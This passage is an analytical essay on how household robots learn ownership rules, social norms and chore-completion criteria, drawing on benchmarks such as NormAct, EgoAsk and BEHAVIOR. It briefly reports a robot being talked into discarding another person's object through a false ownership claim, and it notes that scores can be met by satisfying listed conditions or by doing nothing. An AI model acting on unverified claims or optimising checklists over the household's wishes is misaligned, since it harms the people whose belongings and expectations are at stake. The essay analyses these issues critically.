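Many of these problems would be smaller if the robot asked more questions, but people get tired of answering them. In its whole-room test, APOLLO passed 57 per cent of the movable objects to a language model because its own estimate was too close to decide. If it had asked a person instead, they would have had to answer questions about more than half of the objects, which might have been as much work as tidying the room themselves.

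CLIPR requires much less of the user. Its participants answered up to five opening questions and rated it as less effort than continual correction. But its design also assumes that the user accepts or rejects every decision it carries out, which a computer did in the benchmark tests. At home, whoever already keeps track of where things are would probably do this. In Daminger's couples that was more often the woman, and if she answers all the questions, the robot will learn her preferences and treat them as the family's.

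### An average taste is not a norm

A robot could avoid asking by doing what most people do. The *Housekeep* benchmark defines a correct place in nearly this way. If six annotators in ten keep ketchup in the fridge and the other four keep it in a cupboard, its main measure counts the cupboard as an error. A softer score gives the share of annotators who agree with the robot's placement.

Kant and colleagues rated agreement as fair to moderate for about 90 per cent of their data, after dropping the two of every ten judgements that differed most from the rest. Agreement was low for fruit, medicines and packaged food. By Bicchieri's test, even complete agreement would not have shown a norm, because the annotators were strangers describing where things go and had no expectations of one another. People don't resent a neighbour for keeping ketchup in the cupboard, but they may well blame a parent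 who leaves medicines within a toddler's reach, no matter how many annotators would have chosen the same shelf.

Many of these systems also pick up averages from the language models they use. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) gave ten models 8,707 computer-generated household scenes in which each possible action served a different value. In one, a robot is clearing a storage room for a woman who has stopped to look through a box of mementos. The researchers counted each choice as a win for one value over the others and ranked the values with the Bradley–Terry formula. The models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and to neglect privacy. When the researchers told them to prioritise a value that went against these tendencies, the models chose the wrong action about 80 per cent of the time. So even if a family clearly tells its robot that privacy matters a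 great deal to them, the robot might still act on the model's usual priorities.

Most of what these robots had to learn was unstated fact. They learned it well when a short rule covered the case, and much less well when they had to deal with a whole room and many possible places to put things. Engineers supplied the bodily skill, which was reliable enough for picking up socks and boxes. Deciding what counts as mess took shared judgement, and for that the programs mostly relied on majority opinion, invented users or the room as they found it. Only the packing study came close to agreement in the moment. Its participants stopped the arm and talked until they were satisfied, but a person was steering the robot in those trials.

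## Telling a robot the rules of ownership and manners

Most people who want a robot to leave something alone will tell it so. Saying "Don't touch that, it's Casey's" about a mug takes two seconds and could teach a robot more than a month of watching the mug would. But a spoken rule relies on what the listener already understands. This one doesn't cover Casey's other mugs, or what happens when Casey lends one to a guest.

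### Whose mug is it?

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, point out that a robot can learn three things from being told "Don't, that's Casey's!" about a mug: the mug belongs to Casey, the robot shouldn't pick it up, and Casey's ownership is the reason. Their robot at Yale University learned about ownership from such remarks and stored each of these three things separately.

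The robot stored ownership as a graph linking people to objects, with a probability on each link. The probabilities for one object could add up to more than 1, because people sometimes own things together. It wrote general rules in a small formal language, in which "forbid trash if ownedBy any" meant it must not throw away anything anybody owned. A third store held single cases and exceptions. For example, Blake might let the robot handle everything except a favourite pencil. The robot treated any action as permitted unless a rule or exception prohibited it.

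Because it was rarely certain who owned what, the robot estimated how likely each action was to break a rule. If it was 75 per cent sure that a wallet belonged to Alexis, there was a 75 per cent chance that throwing the wallet away would break a rule. It left the wallet alone if that chance was above a threshold its user had set.

The robot could learn a rule from a single statement. It assumed that people leave out details but don't say "my" when they mean "everyone's". Someone who shouts "Don't touch my stuff!" may well mean "while I'm using it", but almost never means that the robot should leave everybody's things alone. So the robot would narrow a rule when someone had allowed the action in some cases, but wouldn't extend it to other people's things.

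The robot could also work out a rule from examples. After a person had forbidden it to pick up three blocks that had owners and allowed it to pick up one that didn't, it concluded that it shouldn't pick up anything with an owner. It guessed who owned a new object from the object's position and colour and how recently each person had handled it.

### What a complaint reveals

Once the robot knew a rule, it could use complaints to find out who owned things. It applied Bayes' theorem:

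P(Casey owns it | complaint) = P(complaint | Casey owns it) × P(Casey owns it) / P(complaint)

Suppose the robot is about to throw away a chipped mug when someone says that it mustn't. Its only rule about throwing things away protects objects with an owner. Judging by where the mug stood, it had given Casey a 40 per cent chance of owning it and Blake a 20 per cent chance. If those chances are independent, the probability that neither of them owns it is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which leaves a probability of 0.52 that the mug was off limits. If Casey does own the mug, the rule certainly applies, so the new estimate for Casey is

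(1 × 0.4) / 0.52 ≈ 0.77

The same calculation for Blake gives 0.38. The two figures add up to more than 1 because Casey and Blake may share the mug.

Now suppose the robot also has a rule against throwing away food, and the mug is half full of soup. The robot would have expected a complaint whether or not Casey owned the mug. P(complaint) is 1 in both cases, so the estimate that Casey owns it stays at 40 per cent.

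This reasoning assumes that the robot already has the right rules. If someone complains about an object that seems to have no owner, the robot may be wrong about the owner, or there may be a rule it hasn't learned. Tan and colleagues would have liked the robot to weigh both possibilities together, but had no principled way to say how probable each rule was beforehand. The robot looked for new rules only if more than 10 per cent of what people had told it conflicted with the old ones. Otherwise it revised its estimate of who owned the object. In a family that saves its jam jars, for example, the robot might infer for some time that each jar belonged to somebody instead of learning the rule about saving them.

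The researchers tested the program in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three people. When it was given every block's owner and what it was allowed to do with each block, the rules it worked out were 99.5 per cent accurate. When the owners were uncertain and it was given permissions for only a quarter of the blocks, accuracy fell to 76 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for assuming that everything was allowed. In another test, the robot had to throw away every block it was allowed to, and it was corrected after each mistake. It made about six mistakes, while a robot that learned nothing would have made 15. Some of those six were blocks it left alone unnecessarily, a mistake that would do much less harm at home than throwing out a photograph.

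A video shows the program running on a physical robot called Baxter. When it tried to throw away a red object, one of the researchers said, "No Baxter, that's mine!" It then left the other red objects alone too, because it had correctly inferred that they had the same owner. A second person asked it to throw away one of the first person's things, and it refused and apologised. But when the second person claimed to be the object's only owner, the robot threw it away, so a person could get around the rule by lying. Most people would at least have asked how the object had changed hands.

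### Asking about a mug while someone drinks from it

A rule about other people's belongings is useful only if the robot knows whose they are, and people rarely think to explain that. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), people wore smart glasses that showed a household robot what they were looking at and let it ask questions. The system picks out an object, such as a cup, and looks up chores where the robot might later handle it. A language model then lists the personal facts that could change what the robot would do, such as who owns the cup and whether others may use it. It drops any the robot already knows.

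The system scores each remaining question from 0 to 2 on two scales, relevance to what the person is doing and usefulness to the robot. It multiplies the two scores and asks the question with the highest result. "What do you usually drink from this cup?" scores high on relevance while someone is drinking from it. The system defers any question that scores 0 on either scale.

Eighteen people, mostly undergraduates, tidied three sets of five objects in a laboratory arranged like a home. In one round they chose what to tell the robot, and in the others the robot asked them questions, either while they tidied or afterwards. They rated several kinds of burden from 1 to 7.

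| Burden | People volunteered information | Robot asked afterwards | Robot asked during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what the robot still needed to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they had handled an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

The differences in the first two rows were statistically significant, but those in the last two could have been due to chance. Eleven of the 18 participants preferred questions during the task, five preferred them afterwards, and two preferred to volunteer information.

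One participant didn't realise the robot needed to know what a laptop was for until it asked. The participant said that objects' uses and usual places were things "I basically wouldn't say on my own." Another participant complained that the robot said it had remembered an answer but didn't repeat the answer. If it had misheard, nobody would have known until it made a mistake, such as bringing the wrong cup.

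The study measured how hard it was to teach the robot, but not whether the robot then fetched the right things. The objects belonged to the laboratory and the researchers asked participants to treat them as their own, so participants probably improvised some of the habits they described. Each participant taught the robot alone, with nobody there to dispute who owned what.

A robot's question can be relevant and still come at a bad time. Someone pouring boiling water probably doesn't want to answer questions about the kettle. One participant found the many detailed questions "a bit disruptive", and another wanted a way to pause them. Besides knowing which facts it is missing, a robot needs the manners to choose a good time to ask.

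### Manners on paper and in a room

Good manners are harder for a robot to look up than who owns an object. The robot has to judge when it may interrupt, whether it may go through a closed door, and what to do when one person's request affects another. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about such situations, and their written judgments about them are very good.

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as reading in church or belching at a family dinner. They used ratings from 555 Americans, who had each scored 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The language model GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating for every scenario, and its estimates were closer to the averages than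 any single participant's ratings were. Three later models, including GPT-5, did better than at least 96 per cent of the participants.

The comparison favours the models, because their task was to predict the average rating, while the people gave their own. Someone who doesn't mind belching at dinner may know that others do. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard, not their own taste. That seems plausible for belching, but perhaps less so for bringing a dog. A robot new to a house could still use an accurate guess at what most people would think.

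Some of the models' mistakes were odd. GPT-4.5 predicted that people would rate waving to a friend in one's own room 3.0 on average, but they rated it 7.7. The model may have treated the person as being alone. It also predicted 2.7 for reading in church, where people often read from hymn books, but the actual average was 6.4.

Models did much worse when they had to look at a scene. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about what a person wearing a camera should do next, based on 1,077 videos filmed by the wearers. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the wearer has to balance helping against getting stuck too. The model had to choose the best of five actions and the best reason for it. People got both right 92.4 per cent of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 53.7 per cent of the time, and always choosing the same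 option would have scored 25.3 per cent.

The human score is partly a result of how the researchers chose the questions. They discarded 58 per cent of their original items, and two people checked each of the rest, so the test consists largely of situations on which people agree. That agreement also makes the models' errors harder to excuse. By the researchers' count, more than 70 per cent of the errors came from reasoning about norms and fewer than 25 per cent from misperceiving the scene. In one video, women doing housework needed help, but a model working from a written description took the scene for entertainment.

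### Polite when reminded

Those models date from 2024 and 2025. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer ones, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, on what they planned to do rather than which answer they picked. Each model received a first-person picture of a simulated scene, an ordinary goal and a list of possible actions, then wrote a sequence of actions to reach the goal.

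Each of the 550 scenes allowed the model to reach its goal politely or rudely. For instance, it could wait for a conversation to end or interrupt it, or go around a private room or through it. The instructions didn't mention the norm, but the picture always contained the evidence for it.

The models reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials and followed the norm in 24.7 per cent. In 779 of the 1,650 trials, they carried out the instruction but broke the norm in doing so. They respected private rooms less than 1 per cent of the time and never returned a shared object or washed a dish they had used.

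The study compares the models with one another but not with people, so it is hard to know how bad some of these figures are. Many people leave a dish in the sink unless asked to wash it, and a guest who insisted on washing up would annoy some hosts. The result for private rooms is more worrying, because most people would hesitate before entering one.

Reminding the models of the norms helped a lot. The models followed the norm in 43.9 per cent of trials when the prompt named a broad category, such as traffic rules, and in 63.8 per cent when it stated the exact rule. The researchers tried three other kinds of hint, but only with Gemini 3 Pro.

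| Hint given to Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| A broad category of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| The exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| A description of the relevant things in the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Five general norms from a large database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A hint written by a small trained model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

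A plain description of the scene worked nearly as well as the rule itself, even though it didn't mention any norm. The five general norms hardly helped. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model has mostly learned the norms already but fails to identify which details of the scene matter.

That seems broadly right, with two reservations. The people who wrote the descriptions chose which details to include, and mentioning that two people are deep in conversation already hints that a robot shouldn't interrupt them. The researchers also didn't check separately whether the five norms from the database were relevant to the scene. If most of them weren't, they would have been useless to anyone.

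### Where an instruction goes wrong

If a robot walks into a bedroom uninvited, the family needs to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause.

A robot may break a norm because nobody told it the rule. When the models had no hint, Zhao and colleagues attributed failures in 47.3 per cent of all trials to not recognising the norm. Stating the rule reduced this to 12.5 per cent. This is the easiest kind of failure to fix, as long as someone thinks of the rule before the robot acts.

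A robot may also know the rule and apply it badly. Even when given the exact rule, the models broke it in 36 per cent of trials. In about 13 per cent of trials they kept the rule but didn't reach the goal, up from about 4 per cent without a hint. A robot making this second mistake might wait outside the bedroom and never deliver the towels. Repeating the rule won't help with this. The robot has to find a way to satisfy both the rule and the request, such as knocking.

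Finally, a robot may state the rule correctly and then do something else. Zhao and colleagues have a label for plans that fail to turn a recognised norm into action. With the exact rule stated, such plans and misread scenes together accounted for about 15 per cent of trials, so this failure was probably less common than misapplying the rule. But the models only had to write a list of actions. Physical Intelligence's robot from the first section writes its next step in words and then generates the movement, so it could also write "wait until he has finished" and still reach for the plate. These tests were all done on computers, and only watching physical robots would show how often this happens.

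A robot's explanation of a norm is poor evidence that the robot will follow it. Families are likely to overlook this because a person who explains a house rule correctly usually knows how to follow it.

### Rules written at the factory

A manufacturer could spare families some of this work by writing the most common rules in advance. Isaac Asimov made the best-known attempt in a 1942 story, where three laws require robots to avoid harming people, obey them and protect themselves, in that order of priority. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), from Google DeepMind, examines what written rules would keep robots safe in many different situations, and calls a set of such rules a constitution.

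The ASIMOV benchmark tests semantic safety, which depends on understanding what things are and what they are for. A robot arm can move slowly, hit nobody and still set a plastic bowl down on a hot stove. The researchers who built the benchmark included both text and images, and measured how well different models and constitutions did on it.

They also had a program amend the constitutions. For one model-generated constitution, this raised agreement with the benchmark from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. But the amended rules still led to the wrong judgement about one time in five, and a family won't have a benchmark to show which judgements are wrong. Adding more rules would help with the cases someone has thought of, but Garfinkel's et cetera clause suggests that no list can cover every case.

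Rules set at the factory seem better suited to physical safety than to manners, because households agree far more about hot stoves than about closed doors. Safety may also be easier for models. Those that Rezaei and colleagues tested did well on it but struggled to choose actions that make a person's intentions clear to others.

### Reading about families and growing up in one

Harry Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, argues that learning from the internet is not the same as socialisation, which could explain why a model that knows so much about manners might still behave badly. Small children learn to speak, to tell the truth and to distinguish clean from dirty in a family. He thinks this works because a family is so limited. A few people describe the same things in the same way every day, and the child comes to rely on that consistency.

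A language model starts with nearly everything people have put online, where eccentric views can look much like ordinary ones. Companies then correct it by having people judge its answers, which Collins regards as an attempt to socialise it after the fact. He adds that consciousness isn't the issue, because a newborn baby who could read and had the whole internet but no family wouldn't form a stable picture of the world either.

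Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, add that new knowledge spreads first through talk in small, closed groups. Only some of it later reaches print, which is mainly what language models learn from. Their examples come from physics, but they think the argument applies to every kind of knowledge. It may fit homes even better than laboratories, because hardly any family writes down who sits where, whereas scientists eventually publish their results.

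Collins and Thorne tested the idea with a new version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show contestant chooses one of three boxes, one containing a car and the other two containing goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a swap, which the contestant should accept because it doubles the chance of winning the car. Collins and Thorne set the game among the survivors of an apocalypse. In April 2025, all 20 models they tried advised swapping, while all ten people whose answers they counted considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

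This result is entertaining but small. The researchers excluded four of the 14 human replies, two because they gave no explanation and two because they argued about the original puzzle. They also predicted that models would soon get the puzzle right because people would write about it. If a later model succeeds, they can therefore say it copied the answer, so testing their claim again would require a new puzzle.

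The scores on manners are a better test, and they are mixed. GPT-4.5's ratings count against any claim that text can't convey a society's shared standards. Collins doesn't quite make that claim. He thinks language carries a great deal of practical understanding, and that these models succeed because they come closer to socialisation than earlier programs did. The stronger claim, that models fail as soon as a question is new, fits the evidence less well. Gemini 3 Pro followed an unstated norm in two thirds of Zhao and colleagues' simulated scenes when it was given a description of what mattered in them.

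Without the description, it got about one in five right. Hints from the small model narrowed this gap considerably, raising Gemini's score from 21.6 to 50.2 per cent. The small model had no experience of living in a home. It had trained on generated pictures paired with short texts about the evidence in each picture and the norm that applied. At least part of what models lack therefore seems to be ordinary training in what to look for.

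Collins allows that machines might one day acquire an equivalent of early socialisation. He thinks one would have to be raised in a family, much as researchers once tried to raise chimpanzees to use language. It would need to follow speech and recognise objects, which he no longer considers out of reach. Collins and Thorne say that the speech technology is nearly or already here. They add that the machine's exposure would need structure, as a child's does, and that a model learning from unrestricted conversation would be very hard to correct. Household robots could in principle be raised this way. The smart glasses are a modest step towards it, though they collect facts about cups and don't teach the robot how to behave around people. A robot that learned from family life would also have to listen to the family all day, and one of the 18 participants already wanted the recordings kept away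 from the company.

Lowney (2026), another reader of Polanyi, raises a different objection in *The Rise of the Machine*. Lowney disputes the claim in Collins's earlier books that a machine's success at a task shows that people could in principle spell out how to do it. A neural network combines many small inputs into a result that none of them contains, rather as a person recognises a face without attending to each feature. A programmer can't tell from the layers in between what each part contributes. On this view, a robot could learn good manners and its knowledge would still be tacit.

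The owner of the Yale robot could read the rule "forbid trash if ownedBy any", see what was wrong with it and change it. If a neural network had learned when to knock, nobody could check what it had learned by reading it, so a family would have to judge it by watching what the robot does.

Lowney agrees with Collins that computers can't yet do what people do with collective tacit knowledge, and thinks humanlike machines would need suitable bodies and the right social interactions. They disagree mainly about what a machine's success would mean. Neither position can be used to predict how well a robot will behave at a particular family's dinner table, and for now the scores are a better guide.

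Ownership is mostly a matter of unstated facts, and the robot learned these well through language as long as somebody answered its questions and nobody lied to it. Manners depend on shared judgement, and although the models judged written situations well, they often broke norms when they had to plan actions, even when given the rule. Most of the actions took place in simulation, so these studies hardly tested bodily skill. They also gave people little chance to reach an agreement with the robot in the moment. People could skip one of the robot's questions, but in the simulated scenes the model wrote its whole plan in advance, so nobody could wave it in or ask it to come back later.

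## The BEHAVIOR benchmark and what it counts as a finished chore

Zhao and colleagues could count broken norms because they had chosen a norm for each scene in advance. Most tests of household robots measure only whether the robot finished the chore, so somebody has to define "finished" precisely enough for a computer to check. BEHAVIOR, a set of simulated chores from Stanford University, defines it this way for a thousand activities. The winning robot in its yearly competition completed about an eighth of the chores in 2025 and nearly half in 2026, though a household might not have accepted all of that work as finished.

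### A thousand chores that people want done

The first version, *BEHAVIOR* (2021), took 100 activities from the American Time Use Survey. For the larger version, *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected activities from time-use surveys and the advice website WikiHow, then had 1,461 online workers rate, from 1 to 10, how much they wanted a robot to do each one for them. The average ratings of the 2,090 activities ranged from 1.9 to 9.3, with scrubbing the bathroom floor near the top and playing games near the bottom. The researchers kept the 909 highest-rated activities and added 91 from the first version.

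Before the survey, Li and colleagues removed activities that their simulator couldn't handle. These included any that involved other people or live animals (asking for a raise), needed senses other than sight (sweetening food), or required very precise arrangements (setting up a nativity scene). The filter was reasonable for a simulator, but it also excluded feeding someone, helping them wash and seasoning a soup to taste. Only about 6 per cent of the respondents reported a disability, and the researchers suggest surveying disabled and older people separately.

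The chores take place in a simulator called OmniGibson, which has 50 settings, including 23 houses, and more than 9,000 object models. It tracks properties such as temperature, wetness and dirt. A chicken leg counts as cooked once it reaches 74°C, regardless of whether the family would be satisfied with it.

### One goal, line by line

BEHAVIOR defines each chore in a formal language called BDDL. A definition lists the objects, describes how they start out and gives the conditions that must hold at the end. A condition can concern one object (the fridge is closed) or two (the jar is inside the cabinet). Online workers without programming experience wrote one definition for each chore, using a visual editor.

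*How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal of a chore called "rearranging kitchen furniture", which, despite its name, involves putting three appliances in a cabinet.

| Condition | What the computer checks at the end | What the condition leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The first appliance is in the cabinet | Its position | Which shelf it is on, and whether anyone can reach it |
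| The second appliance is in the cabinet | Its position | Whether it is clean, and whether someone was about to use it |
| The mixer is in the cabinet | Its position | Whether it still works |
| The cabinet is closed | The position of the door | Whether the robot slammed it |

This is a specification in the full sense, because a program can check every line. Five experienced reviewers rated definitions from the benchmark and gave them an average score of 4.98 out of 5 for being reasonable. They also judged whether the objects, starting positions and goals were relevant, but none of their four questions covered whether anything was missing.

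Li and colleagues did notice one kind of omission. A program that knows only "open" and "not open" may treat a window as open when somebody has moved it a centimetre. So they defined "open" and "closed" separately, with a gap between them, and read a worker's "not open" as "closed". They thought this safe because "people tend not to add expressions that seem like common sense". Garfinkel's et cetera clause rests on the same observation. A single rule for all doors and windows could repair this omission, but not everything else that the workers thought too obvious to write.

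### Full marks in an unhappy kitchen

Suppose a robot does this chore at breakfast time in a real home, and the other two appliances are a toaster and a coffee machine. It drops the mixer, cracking the casing, and then puts it in the cabinet. The drop is a failure of physical skill. The robot also puts the coffee machine on the top shelf, where the woman who uses it every morning can't reach it. In this case it has missed an unstated fact, which she could have explained in one sentence.

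Two guests who are still eating see the appliances being put away and take it as a hint to leave. Knowing when tidying up is rude takes shared judgement. As the robot passes with the toaster, the woman's husband holds out a slice of bread. If the robot had paused, the two of them would have agreed in the moment, without a word, that the toaster could wait. The robot keeps going and closes the cabinet, and the benchmark gives it a full score because all four conditions hold.

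The dropped mixer comes from a real test. Rasouli and colleagues describe a simulated run in which the robot dropped the mixer, put it in the cabinet with the other appliances and failed to close the door. It received three quarters of the marks, losing the rest only because of the door. The other three breaches couldn't occur in the benchmark because nobody lives in its houses.

### The competition in 2025 and 2026

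The BEHAVIOR Challenge used 50 of the chores in 2025 and 100 in 2026. For each chore, the organisers supply 200 demonstrations, which people recorded by steering the simulated robot. The 2026 collection lasts about 1,950 hours. The robot has wheels, two arms and three cameras, and in 2026 it had to finish within one and a half times the average time that people took. Its score for each attempt, called Q, is

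Q = number of conditions met at the end / total number of conditions

He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, list the leading results on chore layouts that the teams hadn't seen.

| Team | Year and place | Chores | Average Q | Attempts that met every condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 2025, first | 50 | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| Comet | 2025, second | 50 | 0.251 | 11.4% |
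| The North Star | 2026, first | 100 | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| IF1001 (He and colleagues) | 2026, second | 100 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Cyber | 2026, third | 100 | 0.596 | 39.6% |

The new chores don't explain the improvement. On the 50 chores from 2025, He and colleagues' robot scored 0.588 in their own tests, and an agent-based system described in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) scored 0.619.

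The 2025 winners trained a version of π0.5, the program from the first section that puts away dishes in unfamiliar homes (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, 2025). The runner-up, *Openpi Comet* (2025), started from the same program. The winners added a component that tracks which stage of the chore the robot has reached, since a kitchen can look much the same before and after a step. They also replaced the written instruction with a learned code for each chore. This worked well in the competition, but because the robot didn't read instructions, a family couldn't have told it to leave the mixer out.

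The robot in He and colleagues' work does receive the instruction in words. It uses a model that predicts the next moments of video together with the robot's movements. Over three rounds of ten attempts, it stored the honey every time and put clean dishes away completely in 80 to 100 per cent of attempts. It set the whole table in only 20 to 30 per cent, and it never finished picking up the toys, though it met more than 40 per cent of the conditions for that chore.

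The 2025 winners returned with a larger team and came ninth. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 difficult chores to GPT-6 Astra, a language model that controlled the robot by writing short programs. It scored 0.639 on them, compared with 0.108 for the team's trained robot, though a typical attempt ran about 17 times slower than real time. Astra had first practised each chore in other layouts, where it had the goal definition and could check which conditions it had met. This is an efficient way to learn to meet listed conditions, but nothing in the practice would have discouraged behaviour that would annoy a household.

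In 2026 the team also cut each demonstration used to train its own robot at the moment the last condition was met. The 2025 training data had included what operators did afterward, which seems to have taught the robot to stop too early. Most of the discarded footage showed an idle robot, but as with the video that Ma and colleagues trimmed, the cut could also have removed signs of what people expect, such as an operator straightening the chairs.

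### Why the robots failed

Rasouli and colleagues had eight robotics experts watch all 500 recordings of the 2025 winner and sort its failures into ten categories. Failed grasps affected the most chores. The robot often couldn't pick up flat objects, such as books, because it didn't first slide them to the edge of the table. It also bumped into furniture and did things in the wrong order, for instance filling both hands before opening the cabinet. Sometimes it mixed up two chores and put a chicken on the shoe rack or a shoe in the fridge. Any family would object to a shoe in the fridge, but the robot probably put it there because it had confused two sets of training examples, not because it had learned the wrong place for shoes.

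Larchenko and colleagues compared failures on ten chores in both years. If an attempt failed for several reasons, they divided it equally among them.

| Reason | Failed attempts, 2025 | Failed attempts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor dexterity, mostly in picking up and placing | 29.8 | 32.2 |
| Steps in the wrong order | 13.0 | 6.7 |
| Robot fell over | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Robot got stuck | 2.8 | 0 |

Over the same period, complete successes on these chores rose from 20 to 36 per cent. Poor dexterity caused about half of the failures in 2026, assuming the team reviewed ten attempts at each chore. More attempts now reach the difficult handling, which the researchers think is why poor dexterity didn't decline as a cause of failure.

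Neither review has a category for misjudging what a household expects. The closest is Larchenko and colleagues' "reasoning", which covers steps such as taking a knife by its handle after first picking it up by the blade. Both teams were explaining unmet conditions, so they would have recorded no losses from misjudged expectations however rudely the robots behaved. The reviews do show that the 2025 and 2026 robots had more basic problems to overcome first.

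### Scoring what happens on the way

Rasouli and colleagues propose a stricter score, sQ, that gives credit for an object only if the robot also handled it safely:

sQ = (1/N) × Σ (condition met × placed properly × handled safely)

N is the number of conditions, and each of the three factors is 1 or 0. A bottle left on its side gets 0 for placement, and a dropped mixer gets 0 for handling. In the run with the mixer, the score fell from 0.75 to 0.50. Across 20 chores, the 2025 winner's average fell only from 0.256 to 0.239. That small drop may make the robot look more careful than it was, because a violation lowers sQ only if the robot went on to meet the condition, and it usually didn't. On the kitchen chore, the runner-up's score fell from 0.200 to 0.050.

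A second score, seQ, adds a mark for each supporting object, such as a chopping board, that the robot doesn't drop or push out of place. A robot can therefore score without meeting any of the chore's conditions. The 2025 winner met none of them while cooking cabbage but scored 0.389. For a lunchbox chore with six conditions and two supporting objects, a robot that never moved could score 2/8, or 0.25. Rasouli and colleagues allow for this by also reporting what each robot would have scored if it had disturbed no supporting objects. But since a robot can avoid most offences by doing nothing, a household would learn more from separate scores for the work and the care taken.

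Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, measure damage directly, in OmniGibson and another simulator. Every object starts with a health of 100 and loses some whenever force, temperature or liquid passes a limit set for that object. For force, the loss at each moment is

damage = Λ × max(load − limit, 0)

Fragile objects have a larger Λ and a lower limit. GR00T, a general-purpose robot program, opened a microwave door in 92 per cent of attempts but did so without damage in only 4 per cent. It lit a fire in 60 per cent of attempts and damaged something every time.

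The same measure can improve demonstrations. Some operators saw the objects' health on screen while steering the robot, and robots trained on their recordings generally did the chores more safely. Removing recordings in which something lost more than 5 points of health also helped. In 20 trials on a real arm, a robot trained on the filtered recordings behaved unsafely 15 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one trained on recordings made without the health display. Both finished about equally often. The operators didn't have to write rules about bottles or laptops, but people did have to set the limits for each object. Those limits describe materials, so a mug that belonged to somebody's late father would have the same limit as any other mug of its kind.

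Telling a robot to be careful seems to help less. *SafeStage* (2026) gives each task a safety requirement that applies before, during or after the main action, such as dealing with a stacked object before pulling out the one beneath it. Four robot programs finished the task but broke the requirement in 23.9 per cent of all attempts. After a general reminder about safety, the figure was still about 23.6 per cent.

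These tests all concern hazards, on which most households agree. Li, Jiao and colleagues, whose program learned from the changes people make to a room, also built a test of personal preferences from 15 BEHAVIOR activities. One preference was to have everything lying flat on the table instead of stacked. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how well a picture of the finished scene matched the preference. The score therefore reflects human opinion, but the researchers supplied the preferences, so participants weren't judging by their own. Participants also saw only the result, and they couldn't have learned about the mixer from a picture of a closed cabinet.

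### What residents could add to a checklist

There is a good case for keeping the checklist, because a program can apply the same conditions to every team's robot and accept any arrangement that meets them. Scores on the same 50 chores more than doubled in a year, which would be hard to claim with much confidence without fixed conditions. Results still vary between runs. When Rasouli and colleagues reran the 2025 winner's published program, its scores on three chores differed from the official ones by more than 27 per cent, possibly because of small changes in how the simulator drew the scene. Ratings by people would add further variation.

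The designers also know that the conditions are incomplete. In their early experiments, Li, Zhang and colleagues measured how far the robot had displaced objects, and they plan to add simulated people when the technology allows. But the competition ranks teams by Q alone, which is a fair way to compare skill. A buyer who expected "48 per cent of chores finished" to hold in their own kitchen would be disappointed.

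To reflect household norms, a score would need recordings of whole runs with people present, and judges who live together. Strangers like the *Housekeep* annotators can't say what a particular household would mind. BEHAVIOR's chore definitions, each written by one worker, have the same weakness.

One practical method would be to show residents recordings of two runs in which the robot met every condition, and ask which run they would rather have had in their home. Since the robot finished the chore in both, their choice would mostly reflect what the conditions leave out. The Bradley–Terry formula could turn many such choices into a score. He and colleagues mention RoboArena, a project that already ranks real robots by blind comparisons of this kind, though not with a household as the judge. There are now plenty of finished runs to compare, whereas in 2025 there would have been few. Residents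 would also have to say whether they object to the run they didn't choose or just like it less, because only an objection suggests a norm.

BEHAVIOR mainly tests physical skill, which the robots learned largely from demonstrations. In 2026 the best of them could complete almost half of the chores, with no penalty for breaking things. Facts that usually go unstated counted only if a worker had thought to write them down as conditions. The designers settled questions of shared judgement in advance, such as when chicken is cooked. The robots worked in empty houses, so they never had to agree anything with another person during a chore.

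## Figure and 1X robots in private homes

BEHAVIOR uses simulated houses, but in September 2026 the Californian company Figure reported a test of its humanoid robots in 30 real homes that they had never been in before. Figure hopes its robots will arrive with enough experience to cope with an unfamiliar house. Its rival 1X sells a humanoid called NEO, and a remote employee who already has that experience can steer it through chores it hasn't learned.

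### Three chores in 30 rented homes

Adcock (2026), Figure's founder and chief executive, announced that the company had rented the homes around San Francisco Bay, and posted four hours of video of the robots at work. The neural network Helix 2.5 controlled the robots. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of Figure's own report, gives the criteria and the results.

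| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit | Successes without pretraining | Successes with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys are in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels are folded and in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
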